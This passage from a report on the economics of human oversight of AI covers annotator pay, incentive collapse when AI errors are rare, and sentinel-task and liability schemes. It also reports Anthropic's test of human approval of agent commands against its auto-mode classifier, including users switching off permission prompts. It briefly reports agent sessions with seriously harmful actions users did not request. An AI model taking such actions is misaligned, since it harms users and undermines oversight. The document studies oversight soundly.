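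Oxford Economics had the better sampling method, but it gives no response rate, and people who were content with Outlier may have been more willing to answer a ten-minute questionnaire. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked more useful questions about pay. Their largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and most were employees. The Oxford respondents picked up projects on a single platform, so both surveys could be accurate while describing different jobs.

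Unpaid time lowers the median wage considerably. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week. If they also spend eight unpaid hours waiting for tasks, they earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 26% of respondents waited more than eight hours a week. Only 22 people had worked out their own effective wage, and 73% of them believed it had been below the legal minimum at some point. Independent contractors reported a median of about $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but 56% of the contractors had done unpaid training.

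AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study of workers in the Global South in which respondents worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid.

The two surveys mostly agree on motives. In the Oxford survey, 87% of respondents used their earnings to cover rising or recurring living costs. In the other survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. In the Oxford survey, 94% also gave income as a motive, but this means little by itself because few people would deny that money drew them to a job. The answers about people's working week are more informative. Only 23% had a full-time job, 16% were freelancers looking for a full-time or part-time one, and more than half did under 20 hours of annotation a week. If annotation work ran out, 93% would look for income elsewhere.

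Flexible hours probably lower the wage people will accept. Oxford Economics cites a study in which food delivery drivers found being forced out of a preferred shift as bad, on average, as losing 5.3% of weekly earnings. For some annotators, flexibility must be worth far more than that. A third of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had a disability, and one mother at Telus worked while her daughter played and napped because she could not afford childcare. People in this position might stay at $14 an hour when other workers with the same skills would leave.

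Many annotators are also better educated than their tasks require. In the Oxford sample, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 41% had a master's degree or doctorate. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people without a PhD or master's degree were doing the same work on all but one task.

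### How workers respond to pay

The surveys show who does the work at current pay. Researchers can use experiments to measure how many more people would do it if pay rose. Most of the relevant experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers can vary the pay for a small task and see who takes it.

Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, gave workers a dull clicking task in batches and paid less for each new batch. They estimated each worker's reservation wage, the lowest wage the worker would accept, from the pay at which the worker quit. The median was $1.38 an hour, and the elasticity of labour supply at that wage was 0.43. Some workers didn't respond to the wage alone, but kept going until they had earned a target amount, often a multiple of five cents.

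Ten years later, Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found an even weaker response to pay. They used a large set of Mechanical Turk listings to test whether better-paid tasks filled faster. Harder tasks usually pay more, which would hide the effect of pay, so they used machine learning to predict pay and filling time from everything else in each listing, then compared the variation left unexplained. They also reanalysed five earlier experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, meaning that paying 10% more attracts about 1% more labour.

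An elasticity of 0.1 means that a requester who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its labour. Suppose 1,000 people are doing a job for $10 an hour and the requester cuts the rate to $9. Ten of them leave, and the other 990 stay because they were already willing to work for less than $10. If they had taken the job only reluctantly, far more of them would have left. The low elasticity therefore doesn't show that people don't want the work. It shows that few people have a reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, close to the current rate, whereas reluctance would mean that reservation wages are high.

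The 990 stay because leaving is costly. They would have to search for another requester without pay and perhaps pass another unpaid test, and the next requester might be no better. Economists call the resulting power over wages monopsony. A requester who wants one more hour of work has to offer a higher wage, and if everyone gets the same wage, the raise goes to the existing workers too. If *w* is the wage, ε the elasticity and *v* what an extra hour is worth to the requester, the extra hour costs *w*(1 + 1/ε). The requester stops hiring when this cost reaches *v*, so

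*w* = *v* × ε/(1 + ε)

With an elasticity of 2, workers get two thirds of what their last hour is worth, and with an elasticity of 0.1 they get about 9%. Dube and colleagues therefore conclude that employers keep much of the value the platform creates. A requester in this position hires fewer people than would be willing to work at a wage it could afford. If this leads to a shortage of checking, the shortage has little to do with the workers' attitude.

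These estimates come from small tasks and modest differences in pay, and applying them to large differences in pay leads to absurd results. At an elasticity of 0.1, a requester would have to pay 1,024 times as much to get twice as much labour. At Horton and Chilton's elasticity of 0.43, the company in the earlier example, which attracts 80 people at $20 an hour and needs 200, would have to pay about $168 an hour. It would leave its advertisement up for longer or recruit on a second platform long before paying that much.

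Mercor's pay cut from $21 to $16 was, in effect, a much larger experiment on the same question. The company would have lost less than 3% of its labour if the elasticity was 0.1, and 42% if it was 2. Mercor presumably knows which figure is closer to its actual loss.

Besides pay, knowing what a task is for can affect whether people take it and how much they do. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that the objects in the images were tumour cells and that the labels would help medical researchers. They gave a second group no explanation and told a third that its labels would be thrown away. People who were told the purpose were more likely to take the job and labelled more images, though not significantly more accurately. Those who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled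 about as many images as the group with no explanation, but less accurately.

Buyers often don't tell workers what the work is for, though doing so would cost no money. Katya's managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

### Journal referees as a test of expert checkers

How crowd workers respond to a few extra cents is weak evidence of how an oncologist would respond to higher pay. Journal referees are a closer comparison. They are specialists who look for errors in other people's technical work, they are busy with other work, and journals usually pay them nothing.

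Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first had the usual six weeks to write a report, and the second had four. The third also had four weeks and earned $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

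The shorter, four-week deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding the $100 payment cut it to 28. Telling referees that their review times would be published saved only two or three days, but it worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were. After the payments ended, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline, so the money had not reduced their willingness to review unpaid.

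The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested a larger sum, alternating between periods when it offered reviewers $250 and periods when it offered nothing. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 414 people invited with an offer of payment, 53% accepted and 50% completed a review. Of the 301 invited without one, 48% accepted and 42% completed a review. The difference in acceptances is small enough to be chance. Paid reviews arrived after a median of 11 days, compared with 12 for unpaid reviews, and were no better or worse.

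For every 100 invitations, the journal would pay $12,500 for 50 reviews, 42 of which it would have got for free. The eight extra reviews therefore cost about $1,560 each.

The two experiments offered sums that were small for the people involved, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that experts are unwilling to check things for money. If a review takes five hours, $250 is $50 an hour, about the same as Mercor's generalist listing. A doctor may turn that down only because an extra shift would pay more. Neither experiment offered close to $400 an hour.

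The 42% who are willing to review papers for free may not be willing to review AI output for free either. Academics review partly because other academics review their papers. Someone who grades a chatbot's legal brief for an unnamed client has no such reason, so the platform probably has to pay them.

Deadlines are more encouraging, because they cost almost nothing. Referees given four weeks wrote reports as good as those from referees given six, presumably because they put off the work for less time and spent just as long reading. A company could also set an expert a deadline for a safety review. But a rater with five minutes per task has no time to procrastinate, so a tighter limit would only reduce the time spent reading.

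### Where applicants queue and where jobs stay open

For generalists, nearly all the signs suggest that more people want the work than there is work available. Many spend hours each week waiting for tasks, and their pay is often close to the legal minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75, and expected Telus to let him go when the minimum rose to $15. Pay for Google's raters rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023, a raise the union credits to its organising. If workers had been scarce, the contractors would have had to raise pay even without the union.

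Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, reports that Mercor had helped evaluate over 468,000 applicants by February 2025. That is about 16 for each of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025, although many of the applicants were probably seeking ordinary jobs at other companies. This suggests that buyers could hire many more generalists at today's pay but choose not to, so this kind of oversight is limited by budgets rather than by willingness to join, at least while other jobs are hard to find.

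Expert work is harder to classify. AITraining.jobs had added 369 listings since 29 November to reach its total of 4,968. If that pace is normal and the total is steady, the average listing stays up for about 12 weeks. This could mean that platforms struggle to fill their posts, or that they leave advertisements up permanently to collect names for future projects, as Mercor's network of five million suggests. The board's figures also don't separate experts from other workers.

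High pay is ambiguous too, since $400 an hour may be no more than a lawyer could charge a client. A few weeks of listings cannot show whether expert rates are rising faster than lawyers' and doctors' ordinary earnings. If experts in every field were scarce, one platform probably could not advertise $24 for the kind of work that another advertises at $300. More likely, only a few qualifications are scarce, which would fit the ADM+S Centre's observation that specialists, too, have trouble getting the best-paid tasks.

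Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many of the experts who sign up as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and new graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market. Their reservation wages are low for now. If law firms and publishers started hiring again, platforms might have to pay much more for the same people, even if no one had become less willing to check AI.

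The best test would be to offer practising doctors or lawyers the same checking task, each at a randomly chosen rate, say $100, $200 or $400 an hour, and count how many accept. If acceptance rises steeply with pay, buyers can get more checking from experts by paying more. If most still refuse at $400, willingness is a real limit for them, and platforms would have to find out what puts them off the work.

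## Why paying for accuracy fails when AI errors are rare

An employer who pays someone to check AI output sees the result but not the checking. Suppose an AI drafts 100 invoice summaries and gets one wrong. A clerk who compares every summary with its invoice returns 100 correct summaries, while a clerk who approves them all unread returns 99 correct ones and an error that the employer may not discover for months. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations like this, where the worker chooses how hard to work and the employer bears the consequences without seeing the choice.

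An hourly wage pays the careful clerk and the clerk who reads nothing the same. Paying for correct work instead is reasonable as long as the AI makes plenty of mistakes. But as mistakes become rarer, the clerk who reads nothing is right almost as often as the careful one, and the pay needed to keep anyone reading grows without limit, a problem called incentive collapse.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

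In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Workers can see that a careful review will probably find nothing, so they put less effort into it.

A simple model illustrates how much an employer must pay for accuracy when AI errors are rare. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and catches and corrects an AI error with probability *e*, which is the catch rate from earlier for someone with perfect ability. Effort costs the checker *e*²/2 dollars per task, so full effort costs 50 cents and half effort costs 12.5 cents. The employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output and nothing for a wrong one.

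An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the checker misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*). The checker's expected gain is therefore

*R* × (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − e²/2

A little more effort adds *Rp* to expected pay for each unit of effort, and costs *e*. The checker stops where the two are equal, at

*e* = *Rp*

or at full effort if *Rp* is more than 1. To get half effort, the employer must set *R* at 0.5/*p*, and expected pay comes to 0.5/*p* − 0.25.

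| AI errors | Reward for each correct output | Expected pay per task | Loss per error at which half effort is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The checker does the same work in every row, at a personal cost of 12.5 cents. Nearly all the rest of the pay is rent, meaning pay beyond what makes the job worth doing. The employer cannot avoid paying it, because a checker who reads nothing also collects the reward almost every time. When the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks, a checker who approves everything unread earns an average of $499.50 a task, only 25 cents less than one who works at half effort.

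The last column shows how much an error must cost the employer for checking to be worth paying for. If the AI errs once in 100 tasks, half effort catches one error in every 200 tasks, and the pay for 200 tasks is $9,950. Each time errors become ten times rarer, the required cost per error rises about a hundredfold.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the rent the worker can earn.

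### What firms might do about it

Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, lists three ways a sensible firm might respond. It could put off adopting the better AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay more alert when they work with it. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, single out the third when they describe Bastani and Cachon's result.

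The small model also produces cases where a firm is better off with a less accurate AI. Suppose a firm loses $2,000 from each error that gets through. If its AI errs once in ten tasks, a reward of $10 buys full effort, which in the model leaves no errors, so the total cost is $10 a task. If the AI errs once in 100 tasks, full effort would cost $100 a task, so the firm does better to skip the checking and lose an average of $20 a task. That is $10 a task more than it spent with the less accurate AI. An AI that errs once in 1,000 tasks would cost the firm only $2 a task unchecked, so the firm would prefer it to both. The problem arises at error rates in between, where errors are too rare to motivate people to check but still common enough to be costly.

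Athey, Bryan and Gans had already reached a related conclusion in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer who wants a person to put in effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

A less drastic option is to use an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Knowledge at Wharton reports that firms gain from this predictability. In the model, if an AI errs once in 100 tasks and nobody knows where, half effort costs $49.75 a task. If all those errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, the error rate there is one in ten. The firm can then pay $4.75 for each of those tasks and leave the rest unchecked, which averages less than 48 cents a task and catches just as many errors. Somebody has to know which tenth to check, though, and Cachon regards judging when to step in as a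 valuable skill.

### Whether cleverer pay schemes escape

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether any accuracy-based scheme does better than the simplest one, a flat reward for each correct answer. They allow pay to depend in any way on which outputs are correct, as long as it is never negative and an extra correct output never lowers it. They assume that each additional unit of effort is harder for the worker than the last and catches fewer additional errors.

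If workers care only about their average pay, a linear scheme, which adds a fixed amount for each correct output, must have an expected pay of at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. For schemes of any shape, the minimum is *K* × log(1/*p*), where *K* is another constant. This also grows without limit as errors become rarer, but far more slowly. When errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000, the linear minimum rises a hundredfold and the logarithmic one triples. The minimum for schemes of any shape rises faster if workers dislike risk.

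Both results apply to the usual methods of quality control. For example, a company may mix gold questions, which have known answers, into the work. If the AI errs on these at its usual rate of once in 100 tasks, a worker who copies it passes 99% of them. Comparing workers' answers doesn't catch copying either, because two people who both copy the AI will agree.

The general proof is limited because it requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, whereas a company that knows its AI's error rate can tailor the rule. For example, if the AI errs once in 100 tasks, the company could pay about $82 for each batch of 100 with no errors and nothing otherwise. The checker's best choice is then half effort, which earns the bonus 61% of the time, so the expected cost is about 50 cents a task instead of $49.75.

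Paying only when a whole batch is correct has its own problems. The company has to find out whether all 100 outputs were correct, and if it could do that cheaply it would hardly need a checker. A checker who puts in the intended effort still earns nothing on about four in ten batches. A checker who realises that an error has slipped through has no reason to read the rest of the batch. If errors fall to one in 1,000, the batch has to grow to 1,000 tasks. Still, the scheme suggests that incentive collapse is worst when an employer pays task by task, as crowd platforms generally do.

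### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks as a remedy. The company deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong on a small, randomly chosen share of tasks, and a checker who corrects one of these answers earns a bonus. Since any task might be a sentinel, the checker has a reason to read them all.

If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $10, a checker who puts in effort *e* earns an expected 0.05 × $10 × *e* per task, or 50 cents times *e*. That effort still costs the checker *e*²/2, so the checker chooses *e* = 0.5. The company pays an expected 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents a task. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this calculation, so 25 cents buys the same effort whether the AI errs once in ten tasks or once in a million.

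With sentinels, and an AI that errs once in 1,000 tasks, half effort pays for itself if an error costs more than about $500, compared with nearly a million dollars before. The company also has to pay for making the sentinels and for the time people spend on them. It can use fewer if it raises the bonus. A rate of 1% and a bonus of $50 produce the same effort at the same expected cost, but the checker's income then depends more on chance. Yin and colleagues work out the best rate for one purpose, estimating an average from labelled examples on a fixed budget. The best rate is about 9% when basic pay is $1 a task, the bonus is $10 and sentinels cost almost nothing to make.

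The scheme works only if sentinels look like ordinary tasks, because a checker who can always spot the sentinels will do no work on anything else. The checker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If their guess is 4% instead of 5%, effort on that task falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels, which are tasks with planted errors. The company can reuse real mistakes that people have caught, which look natural but may be in short supply, especially if the AI rarely errs. Or it can alter correct answers, which is easier to do in bulk but may produce unnatural errors. When the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks and 5% of tasks are sentinels, about 98% of the errors a checker finds will be planted. This does no harm in itself, because the checker learns that an error was planted only after doing the reading the company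 wanted. It could do harm if the planted errors are all of a few types, since checkers would then learn to look only for those.

To use sentinels, the company must also know the right answers in advance. That is easy for invoices and much harder for new research, where the company may be hiring checkers because it can't judge the work itself. Sentinels can therefore solve a willingness problem only where someone is already able to judge the work.

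A further safeguard is needed when the job is to approve or reject an agent's actions. Yin and colleagues assume that a checker either accepts the AI's answer or corrects an error in it. But a checker who only has to approve or reject could reject everything, catching every sentinel and earning 50 cents a task without reading anything. The company would have to deduct pay for false alarms. That should be manageable, because nearly all the ordinary actions are fine and a person who rejects many of them is easy to notice.

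So far the evidence for the scheme comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues applied it to an election survey and to protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% in the survey and 70% in the protein data. The simulated workers responded to money as the theory assumes. When Yin and colleagues made them respond only 25% to 75% as strongly, the scheme still beat the alternatives. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how real people would respond after hours of reading invoices.

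An employer could also reward any checking it can observe. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, such a reward leads more workers to verify the AI's output. But people can fake the signs of checking, as many participants did in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues.

### Fines, bonds and professional liability

Incentive collapse depends heavily on limited liability, the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) explains that this is why workers keep the rent, meaning pay above the minimum they would accept for the job. An employer who could charge workers for bad results would take that extra pay back.

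A checker's effort depends on the gap between what they receive for a correct output and for a wrong one. When the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks, half effort requires a gap of $500. The employer can create that gap with a $500 reward for each correct output. Paying 37.5 cents for each correct output and charging a fine of about $499.63 for each wrong one creates the same gap. Expected pay is then 12.5 cents a task, which exactly covers the checker's effort, so the paradox no longer appears in the wage bill.

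A checker who does 100 tasks a day for 20 days, with exactly the effort the employer intended, can expect one fine on average. The checker earns $750 for the month with no fines, earns $250 with one, and owes the employer $250 with two. About a quarter of such checkers would get two or more fines. Most people would want considerably more pay to accept a job like that, and many would refuse it. Fines may therefore solve the problem of careless work but make it harder to recruit checkers.

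A bond is a fine that the worker pays in advance and gets back if nothing goes wrong. The employer doesn't have to collect the money later, but the worker has to have it up front. For the average Egyptian data worker in DiPLab's survey, $500 is more than eight months of platform earnings.

The threat of dismissal can encourage care without a cash penalty. If making an error would mean losing a job that checkers value at $500 more than their next best option, they have as much reason to be careful as if they faced a $500 fine. The employer has to make the job that much better than the alternatives, but the same job gives checkers a reason to be careful on every task, so the cost per task can be modest. This incentive is hard to reproduce on a platform where projects last a few days.

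Professionals already face something like a fine. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the loss that a worker personally suffers from a failure simply adds to the reward for success. If that loss is *L*, effort in the small model becomes

*e* = (*R* + *L*) × *p*

A doctor who expects to lose $500 for every AI error that gets past them will give half effort at an error rate of one in 1,000, even without a bonus. The $500 is an average over all missed errors, and most of them may never come to light. If only one missed error in 50 leads to a claim, each claim has to cost the doctor $25,000 after any insurance to keep that average. Liability therefore works best when errors do visible harm and someone can trace them to a named person. It also makes some people unwilling to take responsibility for an AI's work, like the doctor mentioned earlier who refuses to sign an AI's treatment plan.

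A milder approach is to charge workers part of the cost of running the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who decide how many projects to take on and how much effort to put into each. Charging them for the AI on each project leads them to do fewer projects more carefully. If the AI is cheap, the firm can profit by passing on the full cost. If it is expensive, the firm has to absorb more of the cost or workers will stop using the AI.

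### Pride, duty and the fear of blame

People check things for reasons besides money. Fahn and colleagues allow for this by defining low effort as whatever a worker would do without extra incentives, which can include effort from intrinsic motivation. Incentive collapse concerns the payment needed to get more effort than that.

The effect of such motives depends on what people care about. Some take satisfaction in catching errors. If a catch is worth *g* dollars to them, their effort is (*R* + *g*) × *p*, so this satisfaction motivates less effort as errors become rarer, just as the bonus does. At one error in 1,000, a catch would have to be worth $500 to them to produce half effort without a bonus.

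Other people feel uncomfortable putting their name to something they haven't read, whether or not it contains an error. If this feeling is worth *h* dollars for each unit of effort, then

*e* = *Rp* + *h*

With an *h* of 0.3, effort never falls below 0.3, however good the AI becomes. Raising effort to 0.5 through rewards for accuracy would still cost $19.90 a task at an error rate of one in 100, and that cost would rise as errors became rarer. A firm whose checkers have an *h* of 0.5 would get that effort without the rewards.

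Fear of blame, like pride in catching errors, usually weakens as a motive when errors are rare, because people are blamed only when something goes wrong. But it can still be strong enough to keep them checking. A pharmacist would surely give up far more than $500 to avoid having approved a fatal dose, and in the model this is enough to keep them reading even at one error in 1,000. A rater who compares two chatbot recipes for an unnamed client has no such fear.

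Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That follows if the norm is to let no mistakes through, but not if it is to read everything you sign. Earlier experiments on motives don't settle how long people would keep to the second norm if their reading never turned anything up. The unpaid journal referees did as well as the paid ones, but submitted papers often have faults to find. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with medical images suggests that a sense of purpose does more to keep people careful than to make them more careful.

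### When workers stop checking

These calculations assume that checkers know how often the AI errs, but checkers act on what they believe the error rate is. With a $50 reward, a checker who believes the AI errs once in 100 tasks gives an effort of 0.5, while one who believes it errs once in 500 tasks gives 0.1. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overrate the AI can cut their effort so much that, over some range, a larger, more capable AI lowers the joint performance of worker and AI. Workers who underrate the AI put more effort into each project than its real ability calls for, so correcting their beliefs may reduce the firm's profit. Sentinels largely avoid this problem because the incentive they create depends on how often checkers expect a planted error.

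*Delegation and Verification Under AI* adds a third option: the worker can do the task by hand, instead of delegating it to the AI with or without checking the result. The worker's gain from delegating rises linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. This causes the abrupt switches mentioned earlier.

With the values from the paper's illustration, a small difference in checking ability can change how a worker uses the AI. Suppose two workers each get 75% of tasks right by hand, and an AI gets 65% right. At full effort, the first worker would catch 41% of the AI's errors and the second 42%. The first does everything by hand, while the second gives everything to the AI, checks it at about three-quarters of full effort, and gets 74% right. Their results are almost the same, but an employer who set up a review process for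 one would find that the other works completely differently.

Improving the AI can also make the results worse. Consider a worker who is just as good by hand but much worse at checking, catching only about 17% of the AI's errors at full effort. While the AI gets 67% of tasks right, this worker avoids it. When it improves to 68%, the effort saved just outweighs the risk of failure, so the worker hands over everything without checking, and accuracy falls from 75% to 68%. A colleague who could catch two thirds of the AI's errors would use the same AI, check its work, and get 82% right.

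Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show how to estimate the model from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with an AI's help, while the AI alone got every finding right in 14. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. This fits the idea that people give up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

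The problem can also arise without an employer. Aouad and colleagues model people who keep the full value of what they produce, so nobody is hiding effort from anyone. If the AI's good outputs get better while it fails just as often, these people may still cut their effort so much that their average output falls.

### When firms stop asking for care

Faced with a high price for careful work, a firm can redesign the job so that it no longer needs any. Fahn and colleagues call the careful, well-paid version a good job and its replacement a bad one. In their model, careful work always succeeds, and easy-going work succeeds with probability *q*. To make care worth a worker's while, the firm must pay at least

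(cost of careful work − cost of easy-going work) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If easy-going work means copying an AI that errs with probability *p*, then 1 − *q* is *p*, and this is the same 1/*p* as before. But Fahn and colleagues mostly study another effect of AI. Based on studies of writing and customer support, they assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. This widens the gap in effort and raises the wage needed to keep people careful.

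Suppose an analyst's daily report is worth $300 if it is sound and nothing if it isn't. Careful work always produces a sound report and costs the analyst $60 in effort. Coasting costs $40 and produces a sound report 80% of the time. The analyst's best alternative job is worth $35 a day. To get careful work, the firm has to pay ($60 − $40) ÷ 0.2, or $100, for each sound report. The firm then makes a profit of $200, and the analyst has $40 left after subtracting the cost of effort.

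Now AI cuts the cost of careful work to $55 and the cost of coasting to $10. At the old wage, the analyst would coast. To keep the work careful, the firm would have to pay $225 a day (the $45 difference divided by 0.2), which would leave it with $75. So the firm stops paying for careful work, offers a flat $45, and makes an average of $195. The analyst's pay has fallen by more than half, and the analyst and the firm are each $5 a day worse off than before the AI arrived.

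A firm that foresaw this would rather not have the AI. Fahn and colleagues point out that it may have no choice, because employees can use chatbots secretly, and at any given wage each gains by doing so. If the firm can control AI use, it can still profit from bad jobs if workers' alternatives are poor enough. In the example, an analyst whose best alternative was worth $20 a day would accept a flat $30, and the firm's profit would rise to $210.

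The firm would go back to offering careful jobs only if the analyst's alternative were worth more than $155 a day. It would then have to pay well just to attract anyone, so careful work would add less to its costs. Annotators who check AI output and have few other options accept low pay, which makes oversight look plentiful. In this model, their weak position also makes it profitable for firms to offer them jobs in which nobody expects them to read carefully.

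## How carefully people check in practice

If people read less carefully when errors are rare and nobody rewards them for finding any, users who approve an AI agent's actions should be among the least careful overseers. Anthropic's test with a planted command, mentioned earlier, took place in its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

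### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the request had changed, so approving it did no harm.

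Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command they were shown. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

Early in a session, testers refused the command about 17% of the time. After 50 or more requests, that fell to about 5%. People don't forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like, so their ability, *a* in the earlier formula, should have stayed the same. If so, the share of checks they did attentively, *e*, must have fallen by about 70%, whatever its starting value.

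That calculation assumes that the testers who saw the command late were like those who saw it early. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic was comparing different people, and it doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

It is harder to explain why 83% approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, which would be a capability limit. Others may not have read the request, or may have understood it and approved it anyway because the computer wasn't theirs. Anthropic could have measured how many people didn't recognise the danger by showing the same commands to other testers and asking which ones were dangerous.

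Anthropic also had a product at stake, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no reward for catching the command and nothing to lose by approving it, so a programmer would probably be more careful with their own files. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which could have made the testers more careful than they would otherwise have been. The 13.6% is best read as the amount of checking a company gets when it pays nothing for it, and the same people might have caught the command far more often if they had been offered a bonus.

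### What users do with their own code

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and blamed "approval fatigue". Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every word should still approve 99.9% of them.

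Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, often for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature. Still, the rejection rate suggests that people will read what an agent proposes when it affects what they get. Permission requests, by contrast, can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of a project, and refusing one rarely gets the user anything.

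The clearest sign of unwillingness is that users take steps to avoid being asked for approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Some of the rules are sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same harmless test repeatedly, but many let the agent run any Python program, which is close to letting it do anything.

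Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

None of this means people are unable to check an agent's commands. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

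### When the AI is sure of itself

People check more carefully when they are paid for accuracy, but they still check less when the AI seems certain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked about 1,500 American adults to each judge 30 statements as true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning another $20.

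Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. This is mostly sensible for someone with limited patience, because checking helps more when the AI is uncertain. If a reliable AI is 95% sure, copying it earns an average of 33 cents, and a perfect check adds less than 2 cents. At 50%, a perfect check adds 17.5 cents.

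In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues hid the AI's estimate for some statements. When people could see the estimate, they used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent 44.6 seconds per statement instead of 48.3. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's estimate helped more than the reduced effort hurt. The reduced effort did the most harm when the AI was confident that a statement was false. In those cases, the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

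Overconfidence lowered participants' accuracy more. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had copied it, but they gave their own impressions too much weight. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ideal reasoning from the same evidence would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and that eliminating overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7. Overconfidence looks more like a limit on capability than on willingness, since participants were already paid for being right. The two limits overlap, though, because overconfidence was worst among people who hadn't looked anything up.

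These experiments used GPT-4o, which got 73.3% of the statements right. For the 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which got 86.4% right. They calculate that the best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would improve overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the newer AI as they did to GPT-4o.

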